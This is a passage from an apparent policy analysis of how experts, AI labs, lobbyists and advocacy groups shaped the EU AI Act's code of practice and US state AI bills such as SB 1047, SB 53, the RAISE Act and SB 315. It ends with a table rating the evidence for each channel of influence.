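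The Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version that July. This is the most direct influence in any of the five cases, because researchers wrote the text. They still had to work within the Act, and companies had bargaining power even though they didn't write the code, because it would have achieved little if no major lab signed it.

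Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. In the third draft of the code, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers must always assess to a list of further risks to consider. Companies had asked for a narrower code, and civil society groups protested the change. The experts may have agreed with the companies, or they may have decided independently to concentrate on catastrophic risks, which several of them had worked on for years.

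OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the final code, while Meta refused. Anthropic says it has advocated for the code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, among other measures. Advocacy for a measure that succeeded is easy to document, but it shows only which side a company took.

### Five cases compared

The ratings below cover changes made during each law's own negotiation, so text that New York or Illinois copied from California is not counted again. Evidence is strong if the text changed in the right direction at the right time and either an official confirmed the reason or the authors are known. It is weak if there is a match or known pressure, but other explanations are about as good. "Absent" means no public evidence connects the channel to a change in the text, though the channel may still have had an effect.

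| Case | Expert reports or drafting | Labs' own requests | Lobbying by trade groups and investors | Work by advocacy groups | Campaign money and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Absent | Strong for the August amendments, weak for the veto | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| SB 53 | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Absent |
| RAISE Act | Absent | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| SB 315 | Weak | Weak | Absent | Weak | Absent |
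| EU AI Act and code of practice | Strong for the code, absent for the Act | Weak | Absent | Absent | Absent |
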